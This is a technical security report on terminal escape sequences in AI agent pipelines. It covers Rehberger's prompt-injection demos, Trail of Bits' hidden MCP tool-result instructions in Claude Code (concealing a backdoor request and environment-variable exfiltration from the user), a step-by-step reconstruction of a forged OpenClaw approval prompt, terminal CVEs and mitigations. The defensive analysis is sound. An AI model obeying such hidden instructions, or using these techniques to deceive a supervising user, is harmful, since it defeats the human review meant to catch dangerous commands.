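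Apple made a separate change to Terminal in macOS 26.4 that addresses commands users paste in, whereas the DNS request comes from text a program prints. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* (2026) describes a warning that can appear when a user pastes a command. The warning responds to scams in which a fake error message persuades people to copy and run malicious commands, and its text mentions chat agents as one source of such commands.

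### How much more reliable code is

Some assumed numbers show why a program has the advantage in longer attacks. Suppose the attack needs five control sequences and the model writes each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59%. With 20 sequences, the chance falls to about 12%. A correct program prints all five, or all 20, every time it runs.

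The model can write an incorrect program. If it gets the program right 95% of the time, the success rate is 95% for any number of sequences, provided that a longer list doesn't make the program harder to write. Code would then raise the success rate only from 90% to 95% for one sequence, but from 59% to 95% for five.

The independence assumption probably underestimates how reliable direct output is. Once a model has written one raw escape byte, having that byte in its context may make it more likely to write the next one the same way. If the errors always occurred together, all five would succeed 90% of the time. The attacker can also retry, and at 59% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 83% after two independent attempts and 93% after three.

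Much of the advantage depends on the application printing the tool's output. If the model has to copy the five sequences into its answer and copies each one correctly 98% of the time, the overall chance is

$$0.95 \times 0.98^5 \approx 0.86$$

That is still higher than 59%, but the success rate again falls with every added sequence. None of these figures includes the chance that the model obeys the attacker, that the developer has enabled code execution, or that the terminal supports the sequence, and using code doesn't improve any of those chances.

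Programs are also easier to repeat than direct output, which can change from run to run. A tester who saves a program can run it again after an update, without the model, and expect the same bytes.

Many command-line programs check whether their output goes to a terminal and leave out colour codes if it goes to a file or another program. Some tools run programs in a simulated terminal, so the programs include the colour codes. The same command can therefore return control sequences in one product and plain text in another, which matters for testing.

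### Checks, refusals and logs

Searching the program's source for `\x1b` and `chr(27)` catches careless attempts, but Python can produce the escape character in many other ways. A program can compute it with `chr(3**3)`, read it from a file, or import a library for coloured text, in which case the source contains only a name such as `Fore.RED`.

Searching the source code also causes false alarms, because a program that removes control sequences has to contain a reference to the escape byte to find them. Checking the program's output is better, and checking the exact string the application is about to print, after all decoding, is best.

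Refusals are a weak safeguard on either route. A model might refuse if a web page tells it to take over the user's terminal, but a request for a short program that prints coloured text is ordinary programming. The attacker can also supply the sequence in hexadecimal and ask for a program that decodes and prints it, in which case the model may never work out what the sequence does. Rehberger doesn't compare how often models refuse the two kinds of request, so this advantage of using code is plausible but unmeasured.

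Code leaves better evidence when the application keeps it. If a log includes the source code and the tool's result, an investigator can see how the program made the sequence and, in the DNS case, which secret the model typed into the code. A log that stores only the final answer may contain neither the code nor the result. Mindgard warns that a log can also endanger its reader if it stores the raw bytes.

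### Coloured errors and other innocent causes

Most escape bytes in tool output are probably unrelated to attacks. *Configure terminal escape sequence* calls their use "endemic" among command-line programs on macOS.

Python's error messages are a particularly common source of control sequences. When a program fails, Python prints a traceback, a list of the steps that led to the error. Since version 3.13, released in October 2024, Python has coloured tracebacks by default when they go to a terminal. IPython, an interactive version of Python, had done so long before. In Jupyter, a system for running code in notebooks, IPython puts the colour codes in the error report, and the notebook translates them into colours on a web page. A code interpreter built on the same software can return these codes whenever the model's program crashes.

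An application that prints an error report containing color codes in a terminal shows a red error message, but one that displays the report as plain text often shows fragments such as `[0;31m`. Developers who have seen these fragments in an agent's output have found a place where control sequences get through unfiltered.

An application that treated every escape byte as an attack would discard many error messages, which an agent needs to correct its program. The type of sequence is more informative than its presence, because a normal traceback needs only CSI sequences ending in `m`, not directory reports or clipboard commands.

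## What terminals do with the sequences they receive

The same bytes can produce a clickable link in one terminal and plain text in another. The danger therefore depends on the user's terminal, its version and its settings, as well as on which sequences the application lets through.

In December 2024, Rehberger tried his attacks in several terminals and found that the terminals handled control sequences differently. In 2026, other researchers reported that printed text could make Warp, a terminal with built-in AI agents, read the clipboard and could make iTerm2, a macOS terminal, start a program.

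### Colour, sound and a cleared screen

Rehberger built `dillma.py` to test defences as well as attacks. The program sends a user's file to the November preview version of GPT-4o and prints the reply. In the simplest demonstrations, the attacker's instructions were in a file or web page that the user wanted summarised.

The control sequences in the answers changed colours, made text flash, moved the cursor, cleared the screen and made the terminal beep. Nearly every terminal supports most of these functions. The harm is usually small, although clearing the screen can remove a warning that the user hasn't read.

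A terminal's settings also affect how it handles these sequences. According to its *All settings reference*, Warp plays no sound for the bell character unless the user turns the sound on. By default, it also enforces a minimum contrast for named colours, such as red, but not for other colours.

Embrace The Red lists further test cases without separate results, such as changing the window title and printing one character a huge number of times. Terminals have a control sequence that repeats a character a given number of times, so a very short output can trigger this attack, and limiting the length of a model's answer doesn't prevent it. Leadbeater writes on dgl.cx that a repeat count in the billions made iTerm2 run out of memory, a flaw its developer has since fixed. He considers most such crashes an inconvenience, since users can recover fairly quickly.

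### Links that carry data

An OSC 8 sequence contains a web address and turns the text after it into a link, which ends at a second OSC 8 sequence with an empty address. As on a web page, the visible text doesn't have to match the address, so a link labelled "Documentation" can lead anywhere. If the closing sequence is missing, everything the terminal prints afterwards can become part of the link. Rehberger's test cases included an unclosed link.

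In his link demonstration, the address contained data from the prompt. If the user opens such a link, the browser requests the address from the attacker's web server, which can record the data. Apple's Terminal did not support clickable links, so the attack could not work there. The terminal panel in VS Code displayed the link but required the user's confirmation before opening it.

A confirmation helps most if the user can recognise the data. A password in plain text might stand out, but an encoded one looks much like the tracking codes in ordinary web addresses. Most terminals show the real address when the user hovers over a link, according to *Terminal Security*, terminfo-dev's guide to the risks of control sequences. Windows Terminal began limiting the length of the address it shows after the discovery that a very long one could crash the program. The shortened address may leave out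 the data.

Opening a link can also require holding down keys while clicking. iTerm2's release notes, *Stable Releases*, describe a Command-Shift-click that opens an OSC 8 link in a split pane. The key combination makes an accidental click less likely, but it doesn't protect a user who trusts the link.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54699* (2026) describes a flaw in Warp under the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows. If the usual helper program could not open a link's address, Warp passed the address to a Windows command processor. An attacker could therefore craft a link that made Windows run a command when the user opened it. The flaw dates from a March 2024 release, and Warp's developers fixed it in May 2026.

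### Writing to the clipboard

OSC 52 lets a program put text on the system clipboard or request the text already there. It has a legitimate use in text editors running on remote computers, which can't access the user's clipboard directly but can print an OSC 52 sequence to make the terminal copy the text.

The sequence carries the text in base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. A person is unlikely to recognise a command in this form. A code-execution tool can encode the text exactly, so it should help an attacker more with this sequence than with a colour code.

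Rehberger got the output of `dillma.py` to write text to the clipboard, which became serious when the user pasted that text into a shell. A newline acts like the Enter key, so a shell can run a pasted command immediately if it ends in one. Most of the terminals Rehberger tested removed the final newline to prevent this, but some kept it, and in those terminals the attack led to code execution. Embrace The Red doesn't name those terminals.

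Many shells use bracketed paste, in which the terminal puts markers around pasted text so that the shell can tell it from typing. The shell can then display the pasted command and wait for the user to press Enter. According to terminfo-dev, zsh, fish and Bash from version 5.1 turn bracketed paste on automatically. Users of older shells have less protection, even in the same terminal.

Removing the newline from pasted text does not always stop it from running commands. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-26982*, the Ghostty terminal before version 1.3.0 accepted other control characters in pasted text, including the one that Ctrl+C produces, and an attacker could use them to run commands in some shells. The entry describes text that a user copies or drags into the terminal. OSC 52 can put the same characters on the clipboard, so an attacker could in principle combine the two weaknesses.

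An attacker who can only write to the clipboard also needs good timing, because anything the user copies after the sequence arrives overwrites the attacker's text. *Please make OSC52 support configurable and opt-in*, a KDE request filed for the Konsole terminal, describes a case that favours the attacker more. The user copies something harmless while connected to an untrusted computer, that computer replaces the text, and the user pastes the replacement on the main machine. A malicious program that keeps running can keep replacing the text until the attack succeeds. A model's answer prints only once, but it could include a statement that the correct command is already on the clipboard.

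### Reading the clipboard in Warp

Reading the clipboard is more dangerous than writing to it because people copy passwords, access keys and one-time login codes. To read it, a program prints an OSC 52 sequence with a question mark in place of the text, and the terminal sends back the clipboard's contents. The program receives them the same way it receives the user's keystrokes.

Warp let any printed text read and overwrite the clipboard without asking the user. Pelaseyed (2026) confirmed the flaw at Superagent, a security company, and describes the test in *When Terminal Output Owns Your Clipboard*. He used software to operate the real macOS application as a user would, printed test sequences, and observed both effects. He writes that checking the source code or network traffic would not have been enough, because the behaviour appears only when the application runs.

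The affected versions go back to April 2021, five years before the fix. The flaw, CVE-2026-48725, has a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute classes as high (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-48725*, 2026). The score counts the threats to secrecy and to the clipboard's integrity as equally serious.

To overwrite the clipboard, an attacker only needs the user to view output the attacker controls. Pelaseyed writes that this is the only precondition, but stealing the clipboard's contents also requires a way to collect the terminal's reply. The terminal sends the reply to whichever program is reading the user's keyboard. During a remote session, this can be a program on the attacker's computer, which immediately receives any password on the clipboard. A web page or saved file can contain the request but can't receive the reply.

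If an agent prints the request from such a page, the reply probably goes to the agent's input, as though the user had typed it. The attacker then needs a further step, such as a prompt injection that makes the model send the new text to a website. The same is true when the request comes from a program in a remote code interpreter, because the user's keyboard isn't connected to the program, which has usually finished before the application prints its output. Reading is therefore most dangerous when the request comes from a malicious remote host or a live local program, while relayed text from a fixed source is better suited to overwriting. Pelaseyed's post lists the model, its tools and the pages it relays as possible sources of the sequences, but reports no attack that involves a model.

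The fix adds a setting that controls OSC 52 and denies access by default. Warp documents it as `osc52_clipboard_access`, with the values `deny`, `write_only` and `read_write`. Users who need to copy from a remote editor can choose `write_only`, which still allows terminal output to replace the clipboard's contents but not to read them. Pelaseyed found no reliable workaround for affected versions, so users of those versions have to update.

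The sources disagree slightly about which release is safe. Pelaseyed and INCIBE name the release of 6 May 2026, but Warp's *Changelog* entry for it doesn't mention the clipboard. *CVE-2026-48725*, from the vulnerability-tracking service OffSeq, repeats the 6 May version in its description but lists every version before 13 May as affected. An administrator can avoid the discrepancy by installing the 13 May release, and should also check that nobody has changed the setting.

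The release of 6 May also fixed a worse flaw, with a severity score of 8.8, that had been present since March 2025. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48720* (2026), text from a remote computer could make Warp create a file on the user's machine without confirmation. An attacker could use this to overwrite existing files and keep access to the computer. A company that turned off clipboard access but didn't update would still have been exposed.

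### Clipboard settings in other terminals

Warp was unusual in letting any output read the clipboard. Leadbeater found that few terminals allowed clipboard reads at all, and he regarded writing as less of a concern. xterm was an important exception. Its developers enabled both reading and writing by default, but Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD turned them off in the versions they distributed, so the risk to an xterm user can depend on the version. Where reading is on, an attacker who controls a remote computer can watch the clipboard over an SSH connection, even while the terminal is in the background.

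Konsole uses a more common compromise. According to a KDE request from December 2025, it let programs write to the clipboard and had no setting to stop them. A commenter on the request wrote that Alacritty and Ghostty have separate settings for copying and pasting.

Published tables of other terminals' defaults conflict. terminfo-dev lists Ghostty, iTerm2, kitty and WezTerm as allowing writes and blocking reads, and Apple's Terminal as blocking both until the user changes a setting. The documentation of ezpn, a program that splits a terminal window into several sessions, lists kitty and WezTerm as supporting reads and Apple's Terminal as accepting writes. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict, because a terminal can support reads but keep them off or ask first. The disagreement about Apple's Terminal is harder to explain. Neither table comes from the terminals' makers, so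 a company should test the versions its employees use.

Programs that sit between the application and the terminal can also change the result. For example, ezpn can drop OSC 52 sequences under its own policy. A tester who runs an agent inside such a program may see no clipboard access, even though the same agent accesses the clipboard when run directly in the terminal.

A terminal can also ask the user for permission. kitty's *Copying all data types to the clipboard* describes a newer sequence, developed as an extension of OSC 52, that lets a terminal ask the user and report a refusal to the program. Asking keeps clipboard access available for remote work and lets the user stop an unexpected request. It helps only if the user can tell where a request came from, which can be hard in an agent session because output from the harness, the model and a relayed web page all goes to the same terminal.

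### A text file that starts a program in iTerm2

Clipboard access and links are intended features that an attacker can misuse. In the iTerm2 case, the terminal mishandled its own messages.

iTerm2 has a feature that helps with SSH sessions, in which a user types commands on a remote computer. It sends a small script called the conductor to the remote computer, then exchanges messages with it to change directories, upload files and run commands. The messages are control sequences in the same stream as the text on the screen. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, reports that iTerm2 accepted such messages from any printed text, including text that no conductor had sent.

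An attacker could therefore write the conductor's messages into a text file. When the user displayed the file with `cat`, iTerm2 behaved as if a remote session had begun and sent its usual requests. There was no remote computer to receive them, so they reached the shell on the user's own Mac, which treated them as typed commands. Most of them weren't valid commands and failed. But the attacker could make part of one request match the path of a program file, and if that file existed, the shell ran it.

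The attack thus needs both the text file and the program. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) also states that the malicious program must be in the user's working directory. An unpacked archive can put both files there, as in Nguyen's demonstration, and so could a downloaded code repository. Leadbeater had earlier pointed out that an attacker who can partly control a terminal's replies and create a file with a matching name may be able to run code.

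Nguyen mentions files, server responses and login messages as possible sources of the text, but not a language model's answers. If a program prints a model's answer and then exits, as `dillma.py` does, the shell would read iTerm2's requests, much as it did after `cat`. An interactive agent still running would probably receive them in its own input box, so the published attack might not work there without changes. Nguyen's team found the flaw with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

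CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41253*, an entry from Croatia's national security response team, gives the iTerm2 flaw a score of 6.9 and rates the attack as complex. The score is calculated as if the user does nothing, although somebody has to display the file. Warp's clipboard score counts viewing the output as a user action. By that standard, the iTerm2 flaw would score 6.5, further below Warp's 8.1.

Nguyen's team reported the flaw on 30 March 2026, and the corrected source code was public the next day. Most users had to wait for a stable release. VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution through SSH integration* identifies version 3.6.10, built on 20 April, as apparently the first with the fix. During those 20 days, anyone could study the correction while users of the stable version remained exposed. Nguyen's team rebuilt the attack from the correction alone, although this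 is easier for people who already know the flaw. Later releases include version 3.7.4, which was built on 8 October 2026 according to iTerm2's change list.

Warp had a similar but less severe flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54686* (2026), it accepted certain messages about the state of a session without checking that its own shell integration had sent them. An attacker could forge these messages to alter the terminal's information about the session, and the flaw scored only 4.3. In iTerm2, by contrast, the terminal's replies to forged messages could reach the shell as commands.

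### What each effect requires

The effects below occur only if the application prints the sequence unfiltered in the user's terminal. The last column lists what the user has to do besides viewing the output. If the table lists a fix, newer versions should be safe from that effect.

| Effect | Terminal | Setting or other condition | Further user action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change colours, move the cursor or clear the screen | nearly all | none | none |
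| Beep | most | sound on; off by default in Warp | none |
| Exhaust the terminal's memory | iTerm2 before its fix | none | none |
| Leak data through a link | those with clickable OSC 8 links, such as VS Code's | data from the prompt in the address | open the link; in VS Code, also confirm |
| Run a command through a link | Warp under WSL, March 2024 to May 2026 | the usual link helper fails | open the link |
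| Replace the clipboard's contents | Warp before its fix; Konsole as of December 2025; others that allow it | OSC 52 writing allowed | none |
| Run a command from the clipboard | those that keep the final newline | OSC 52 writing allowed; shell runs pasted text at once | paste into the shell |
| Steal the clipboard's contents | Warp before its fix; xterm where the distributor has left access on | OSC 52 reading allowed; attacker can collect the reply | none |
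| Create or overwrite a local file | Warp, March 2025 to May 2026 | none | none |
| Leak data through a DNS lookup | Apple's Terminal, at least in older versions of macOS | none | none |
| Start a program by displaying text | iTerm2 up to 3.6.9 | attacker's program at a matching path | display the text from the directory that contains the program |

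## Tool results in Claude Code that hid text from the user

In April 2025, Trail of Bits used control sequences to hide instructions meant for a model from the person supervising it. The sequences changed colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen, which nearly every terminal allows. They did not damage the computer, but they were dangerous because the model read the hidden text and acted on it.

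The escape bytes came from an MCP server, a program that provides tools to a client such as Claude Code. The client passed the server's text to both the model and the terminal, so the model didn't have to write the bytes itself or, as Gemini did, write a program that printed them.

### A sentence in white text

The researchers' server offered a tool called `send_instructions`, which they described as a source of information about the user's network. In the tool's description, they told the model to call it first whenever the user asked about programming, software security or IT, and presented this as a compliance requirement. The tool returned what looked like an inventory listing a typical Ubuntu system and a Mac with VS Code, Photoshop and the Epic Games launcher.

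One of these entries was a sentence claiming that the user's Windows environment required Python downloads from an Artifactory server at 192.168.1.99. Companies use Artifactory to store and distribute software packages internally, so the claim is plausible. The server that sent the entries put ESC `[38;5;231;49m` before the sentence and a reset after it. The parameters `38;5;231` select white from a palette of 256 colours, and `49` selects the terminal's default background. On a white background, the user saw only blank space.

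The model suggested in its answer that the user download packages from the attacker's server. A developer who followed this advice could install malicious code and pass it on to everyone who uses the project.

The suggestion was visible, so a user who knew that the company had no such server could have rejected it. But the user couldn't see where the suggestion came from, and might have assumed that the model had found the address in the company's own settings. A real attacker would need a different address, such as a domain name that looks internal, because addresses beginning with 192.168 work only inside a local network.

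### What each method needs

The white sentence is readable in the dark themes many developers use, although Trail of Bits describes the default background as white in most terminals. Black text would be readable in light themes instead. Setting both the text and the background to white (`48;5;231` for the background) makes the sentence unreadable under any theme, but leaves a conspicuous white block on a dark screen.

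Some terminals adjust colours to keep text legible. Warp's default contrast setting covers only named colours, so it probably wouldn't reveal text in colour 231, which comes from the larger palette. The characters are still there in any terminal, so a user who selects the blank space or copies the result into an editor will find the sentence.

Cursor movement lets the server hide the instruction by printing other text over it on the screen. In the published example, the instruction tells the model to run a command before creating any new file. The command is supposed to send the user's environment variables, which often include access keys, to an attacker's website. The server then moves the cursor back up and prints a report of a code scan that found no vulnerabilities in 1,623 files.

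This works only if the attacker knows how many lines the instruction takes up, which depends on the width of the window. Suppose the instruction is 140 characters long and the server moves the cursor up one line before printing the harmless text.

| Window width | Lines the instruction fills | Where the harmless text starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 characters | 1 | the line above the instruction | the instruction stays visible unless the harmless text is long enough to reach it |
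| 80 characters | 2 | the first line of the instruction | a long enough text covers everything |
| 60 characters | 3 | the second line of the instruction | the first 60 characters stay visible |

An attacker can make the count more predictable by breaking the instruction into short lines. The replacement must also cover every character, or fragments of the instruction will remain at the ends of lines. Mistakes are easy to make. The example's code moves the cursor up two lines with `[2F`, but the explanation gives the sequence as `[1F`, which moves it up only one.

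Clearing the screen can hide much longer instructions and doesn't require an exact line count. The server moves the cursor to the top left corner and erases everything from there to the end of the screen. In the example, this hides a detailed request to build a backdoor into the user's software. If someone starts the program with the option `--shell`, it connects to the attacker's computer and runs the commands it receives. In the hidden text, the attacker also tells the model not to mention the feature, claiming that the user already knows about it.

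This sequence erases only the visible screen. If the instruction is taller than the window, its first lines have already moved into the scrollback, where the user can scroll up to find them. The sequence also erases everything else on the screen, including earlier parts of the conversation. To make the missing text less suspicious, the server adds blank lines, so that a long result seems to have pushed the older text out of view.

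Trail of Bits also lists misleading links, which work only if the terminal supports clickable links and the user opens one. They target the user directly and don't depend on the model following any instructions.

### How much the hiding adds

The attack works only if the terminal hides the instruction and the model follows it. Control sequences help hide the instruction, but a model that resists instructions in tool results will ignore hidden ones as readily as visible ones. Training against prompt injection therefore helps, even though it doesn't stop relayed bytes from reaching the terminal.

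Hiding the instruction matters only if the user would otherwise have read the tool result and objected. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show some users the plain version and others the hidden one, then count how many in each group noticed the instruction. Trail of Bits did not run this comparison or report how often the model followed the instruction.

The study is strong evidence that Claude Code 0.2.76 passed control sequences from MCP servers to the terminal. A few tests are enough to show this for one version, because software either filters these bytes or it doesn't. The white-text demonstration also shows that the model followed the hidden sentence at least once.

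The evidence for the other methods is weaker. Trail of Bits published screenshots only for the colour method. The command in the cursor example lacks a closing bracket, so it would fail unless the model repaired it. These examples are best read as illustrations of what a terminal permits. Trail of Bits tested only Claude Code but suggested that other command-line agents could have the same weakness, depending on how they treat control sequences.

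Claude Code users may also read fewer tool results now than they did in 2025. According to Claude Code's changelog, a view added in April 2026 reduces tool activity to a one-line summary. Someone using that view may never see the text an attacker would want to hide, so an instruction in ordinary visible text would work just as well as a hidden one.

Anthropic has also reduced the number of decisions users make. Since 28 September 2026, interactive sessions have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). In this mode, a classifier reviews many of the actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Terminal colours can't affect the classifier, because its input doesn't come from the screen. But the harmful step in the white-text example was advice in an ordinary answer, which a check on actions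 could easily miss.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven MCP clients and rates Claude Code's risk from prompt injection and poisoned tools as low to medium, partly because users can see commands before they run. When a tool result is hidden, the user still sees the command that follows, but not the context that would make it look suspicious.

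### Instructions in the tool's description

An instruction in a tool's description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. In *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), Trail of Bits calls this "line jumping", because the attack takes effect before the user has any tool call to approve.

In the white-text example, the description was in plain text, and its capital letters and insistence that compliance was mandatory might have alarmed anyone who read it. Version 0.2.76 didn't filter descriptions either, so an attacker could have hidden these passages with the same methods.

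Trail of Bits advises users to inspect a tool's code and descriptions before installing it. This helps when the server runs on the user's own computer, because `\x1B` stands out in a code editor. It helps less when the server runs elsewhere, because the user can't see the code and the operator can change it at any time.

Code review can also miss the danger when the server is not malicious. Bright Security's *AESI* describes a test for MCP servers that fetch web pages and return their contents. The attacker only needs to control a page and use control sequences to hide an instruction in it. The server then passes the sequences on with the rest of the text. A reviewer would find no suspicious characters in the server's code, because the flaw is a missing filter. Bright Security's ratings for the flaw work out to a severity score of 6.3 out of 10, below the 8.1 for Warp's clipboard flaw. Bright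 Security assumes that the user takes some action and that the direct effects are limited.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Since version 0.2.76, Anthropic has made several changes to Claude Code that deal with control characters or misleading displays. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.114 by 18 April 2026. In the table, a "skill" is a set of instructions, sometimes with commands, that a user or project adds to Claude Code.

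| Date in 2026 | Change | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Claude Code shows a multi-line command in full even if the first line is a comment | users, who could previously see a harmless comment in place of the command |
| 2 October | the built-in substitute for GitHub's command-line program stops sending control characters from file names, filters and error messages to the terminal | the terminal in certain cloud sessions |
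| 5 October | skills and custom commands refuse shell commands with raw control characters other than tab and newline | users who run commands that someone else wrote |
| 14 October | Claude Code stops offering skills and commands whose file or folder names contain hidden or direction-changing characters | users choosing a skill by its name |
| 26 October | JSON output spells out one-byte control characters and invisible formatting characters | people who print the JSON in a terminal |

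The October fix for the GitHub substitute closes the same kind of gap that Trail of Bits found in a different component. A year and a half after the study, text from an outside source still reached the terminal with its control characters intact. Anthropic evidently treats such characters as a problem, but seems to have dealt with them one component at a time.

None of these changes covers the display of MCP results. The closest entry is from 2 April 2026, when Anthropic made a routine called `stripAnsi` faster. Its name suggests that Claude Code could remove control sequences by then. But programs also use such routines for other purposes, such as measuring how wide a coloured line will be on the screen, so the entry doesn't establish that Claude Code removes control sequences from MCP results before showing them.

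In March 2026, Anthropic also capped MCP descriptions at 2 KB to save space in the model's context. In October, it raised the usual limit to 4,096 characters. The description of `send_instructions` has about 800 characters, so either limit would have allowed it.

It is therefore unclear whether or when Anthropic fixed the original problem. A fix could be in one of the many releases between April 2025 and March 2026, or in one of the long lists of fixes that Anthropic's notes collapse. The full-screen mode added to Claude Code in April 2026 increases the uncertainty, because a program that draws the whole window itself may handle colours and cursor movements differently from one that prints line by line. Trail of Bits reports no response from Anthropic, so it is also unclear whether the company accepted the behaviour as a vulnerability or considered users responsible for choosing a trustworthy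 server.

### Proposals for MCP itself

Trail of Bits wanted a solution that didn't depend on each client. It proposed filters in the software development kits (SDKs) that programmers use to build MCP clients and servers, explicit guidelines for clients that run in a terminal, and automatic detection of suspicious formatting. It is unclear whether the MCP specification or the official SDKs have adopted any of these. Since 6 October 2026, Claude Code has by default tried to use protocol version 2026-07-28 with servers on the user's computer, but a client that uses a newer protocol version doesn't necessarily filter what it displays.

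In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a test version of mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the client and the server and checks every message. When a user adds a server, the program blocks all the server's tools until the user has reviewed and approved their descriptions. During the review, it displays each escape byte as the letters ESC, so the user can see text that would otherwise be hidden. If a description later changes, the program blocks that tool again.

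Approval works for descriptions because they normally stay the same between updates, but a tool's result can change every time. In the white-text example, the review would have shown the user the suspicious description, but the white sentence would have arrived later, in the result. To expose it, the user has to turn on an option that replaces escape bytes with visible text in results too. The program does this before the text reaches the client, so the model and the user get the same version.

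The review also takes effort, and Trail of Bits warns that users who often see approval requests may stop reading them. It recommends that organisations whose servers change often have security engineers do the reviews centrally.

A separate group of engineers proposed the Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a change to the MCP specification and SDKs that uses digital signatures to show that a tool's definition is authentic and unaltered. This would stop someone from quietly changing an approved description, but a malicious developer could still sign a description full of control sequences. ETDI also requires the makers of clients and servers to manage signing keys, whereas the Trail of Bits program works with existing software.

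Other developers have added protections to their own products. Bagabas's *fix(tui): escape ANSI escape sequences and control characters in tool* made the terminal agent Crush display escape sequences in tool content as visible text. LangChain's *sanitize control chars* documents a function for cleaning untrusted text, including tool output and error messages from MCP servers. Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* describes an MCP server that strips invisible and control characters from every result before sending it, because administrators can write free text in many of the fields it returns. A user who connects several servers to one client can't rely on all of them to strip these characters.

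## Approval prompts, status lines and programs that print untrusted text

An agent that asks before it runs a command relies on the user to read the command correctly. Between March and August 2026, security advisories described flaws in three programs that let outside text change what a user reads in a terminal. The flaws affected the approval prompt of the AI agent OpenClaw, a status line called Claude HUD that users can add to Claude Code, and many commands of `gh`, GitHub's command-line program.

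### A forged question in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It supports the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard that connects an agent to a client, the program the user works in, such as a code editor. To use a tool, the agent sends the client a permission request. The request includes a title, such as `exec: uname -a`, which the client displays when it asks the user for approval.

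OpenClaw's command-line client printed these titles with their control sequences intact. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-35651, affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24 and let a title falsify both the approval prompt and the permission log.

OpenClaw (2026) includes a forged prompt in the tests for the corrected version. The client's log entry consists of an empty line, the label `[permission requested]`, the title, and two notes, `(exec)` and `[exec_capable]`. The table shows what would happen if the client printed the test's title there unfiltered.

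| Part of the title | What the terminal does |
|---|---|
| `exec: ` | displays the tool's name after the label |
| ESC `[2K` | erases the whole line, including the label and the tool's name |
| ESC `[1A` | moves the cursor up one line |
| ESC `[2K` | erases that line too |
| `[permission] Allow "safe"? (y/N)` | displays a false question |
| a newline and `next` | continues on the line below |

The result would look slightly odd. Erasing a line leaves the cursor in the same column, so the false question would start after a gap of 29 characters, and the two notes would still appear after "next". A careful attacker would add a carriage return to close the gap and also hide the notes.

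The tests contain enough detail to reconstruct a complete attack, although neither they nor the advisory describes one. The tests show that OpenClaw builds a shell command's title from the command itself, so anyone who can influence the command can influence the title.

1. A web page or file contains hidden instructions that make the model request a harmful shell command. After the command come a comment sign, which makes the shell ignore the rest of the line, some control sequences and the text of a harmless question.
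2. OpenClaw copies all of this into the title.
3. The client prints the title. The terminal erases the harmful command and displays the harmless question.
4. The user reads the question and types `y`.
5. The client sends its approval to the agent, which runs the harmful command.

The client's reply contains only the option the user chose, not what was on the screen, so the agent can't detect whether the user saw false text. Someone who later prints the permission log in a terminal could see the same false text.

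This attack works against an honest agent that has received bad instructions. A malicious agent needs it less, because under ACP the agent runs the tool itself and could skip the request.

### What OpenClaw's fix changed

OpenClaw now cleans titles where it creates them. It turns each escape byte into the visible text `\x1b`, so the test's title appears as one line that starts with `exec: command: \x1b[2K`. The harmful command would stay on the screen, along with clear evidence of tampering.

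The client also removes control sequences from every title it receives, because users can connect it to other ACP agents, which may not clean their titles. Removing the sequences leaves less evidence of them than escaping does. The test's title becomes `exec: [permission] Allow "safe"? (y/N) \nnext`, where the false question still appears but now follows the tool's real name on the same line.

OpenClaw already had a routine for removing control sequences, but it recognised only colour codes and links. The fix extended it to all CSI sequences, including those that move the cursor or erase lines.

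OSV's description gives 2026.3.25 as the first safe version, as does *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 < 2026.3.25* from VulnCheck, the security company that scored the flaw. OSV's machine-readable range gives 2026.3.28 instead, possibly because OpenClaw never published 2026.3.25 as a normal release. Version 2026.3.28 is the safer minimum.

Removing control sequences doesn't make a title accurate. A proposal on the Agent Client Protocol website says the title is readable text for one action and that an agent may translate it or generate it from the tool's input, so a client can't reliably tell the user which tool the agent is about to use. Agents also fill in titles carelessly. Good First Issue's *ACP* (2026), a copy of a bug report about Google's Gemini CLI, describes titles that mixed conversational text with the command awaiting approval.

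Another Agent Client Protocol proposal would let a permission request contain the exact command and its working directory in separate fields. The client could then display the command instead of a description. The client would still have to neutralise control sequences in the command, because the attacker in the reconstruction puts them there.

### Whether "medium" fits a flaw in the consent step

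The OpenClaw flaw scores 5.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 4.3 under version 3.1, both of which count as medium. Version 3.1 is easier to check by hand because it adds two numbers, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for the harm.

The scorers assumed that the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no account and requires some action by the user. Version 3.1 assigns a value to each assumption:

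$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 2.84$$

The score includes limited harm to integrity (the accuracy of data) and no harm to secrecy or availability, which adds $6.42 \times 0.22 \approx 1.41$. The total is about 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3. The score therefore reflects only the false text on the screen, not the command that the user approves because of it.

Counting the command changes the result considerably.

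| Harm counted | Value for harm | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited harm to integrity | 1.41 | 4.3 | medium |
| Serious harm to integrity | 3.60 | 6.5 | medium |
| Serious harm to secrecy, integrity and availability | 5.87 | 8.8 | high |

A shell command can read, change or delete anything the user can, so the last row describes the worst case for someone who runs OpenClaw without a sandbox. Its score may overstate how easy the attack is, because the attacker has to both influence the model and get the screen layout right. If the scorer rates the attack as complex, the score falls from 8.8 to 7.5, which is still high.

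One could argue for a lower score because the user has to be present and agree, and a forgery that leaves fragments behind may arouse suspicion. False text does little further harm to users who approve everything without reading, and the approved command can't do much in a sandbox that contains nothing valuable.

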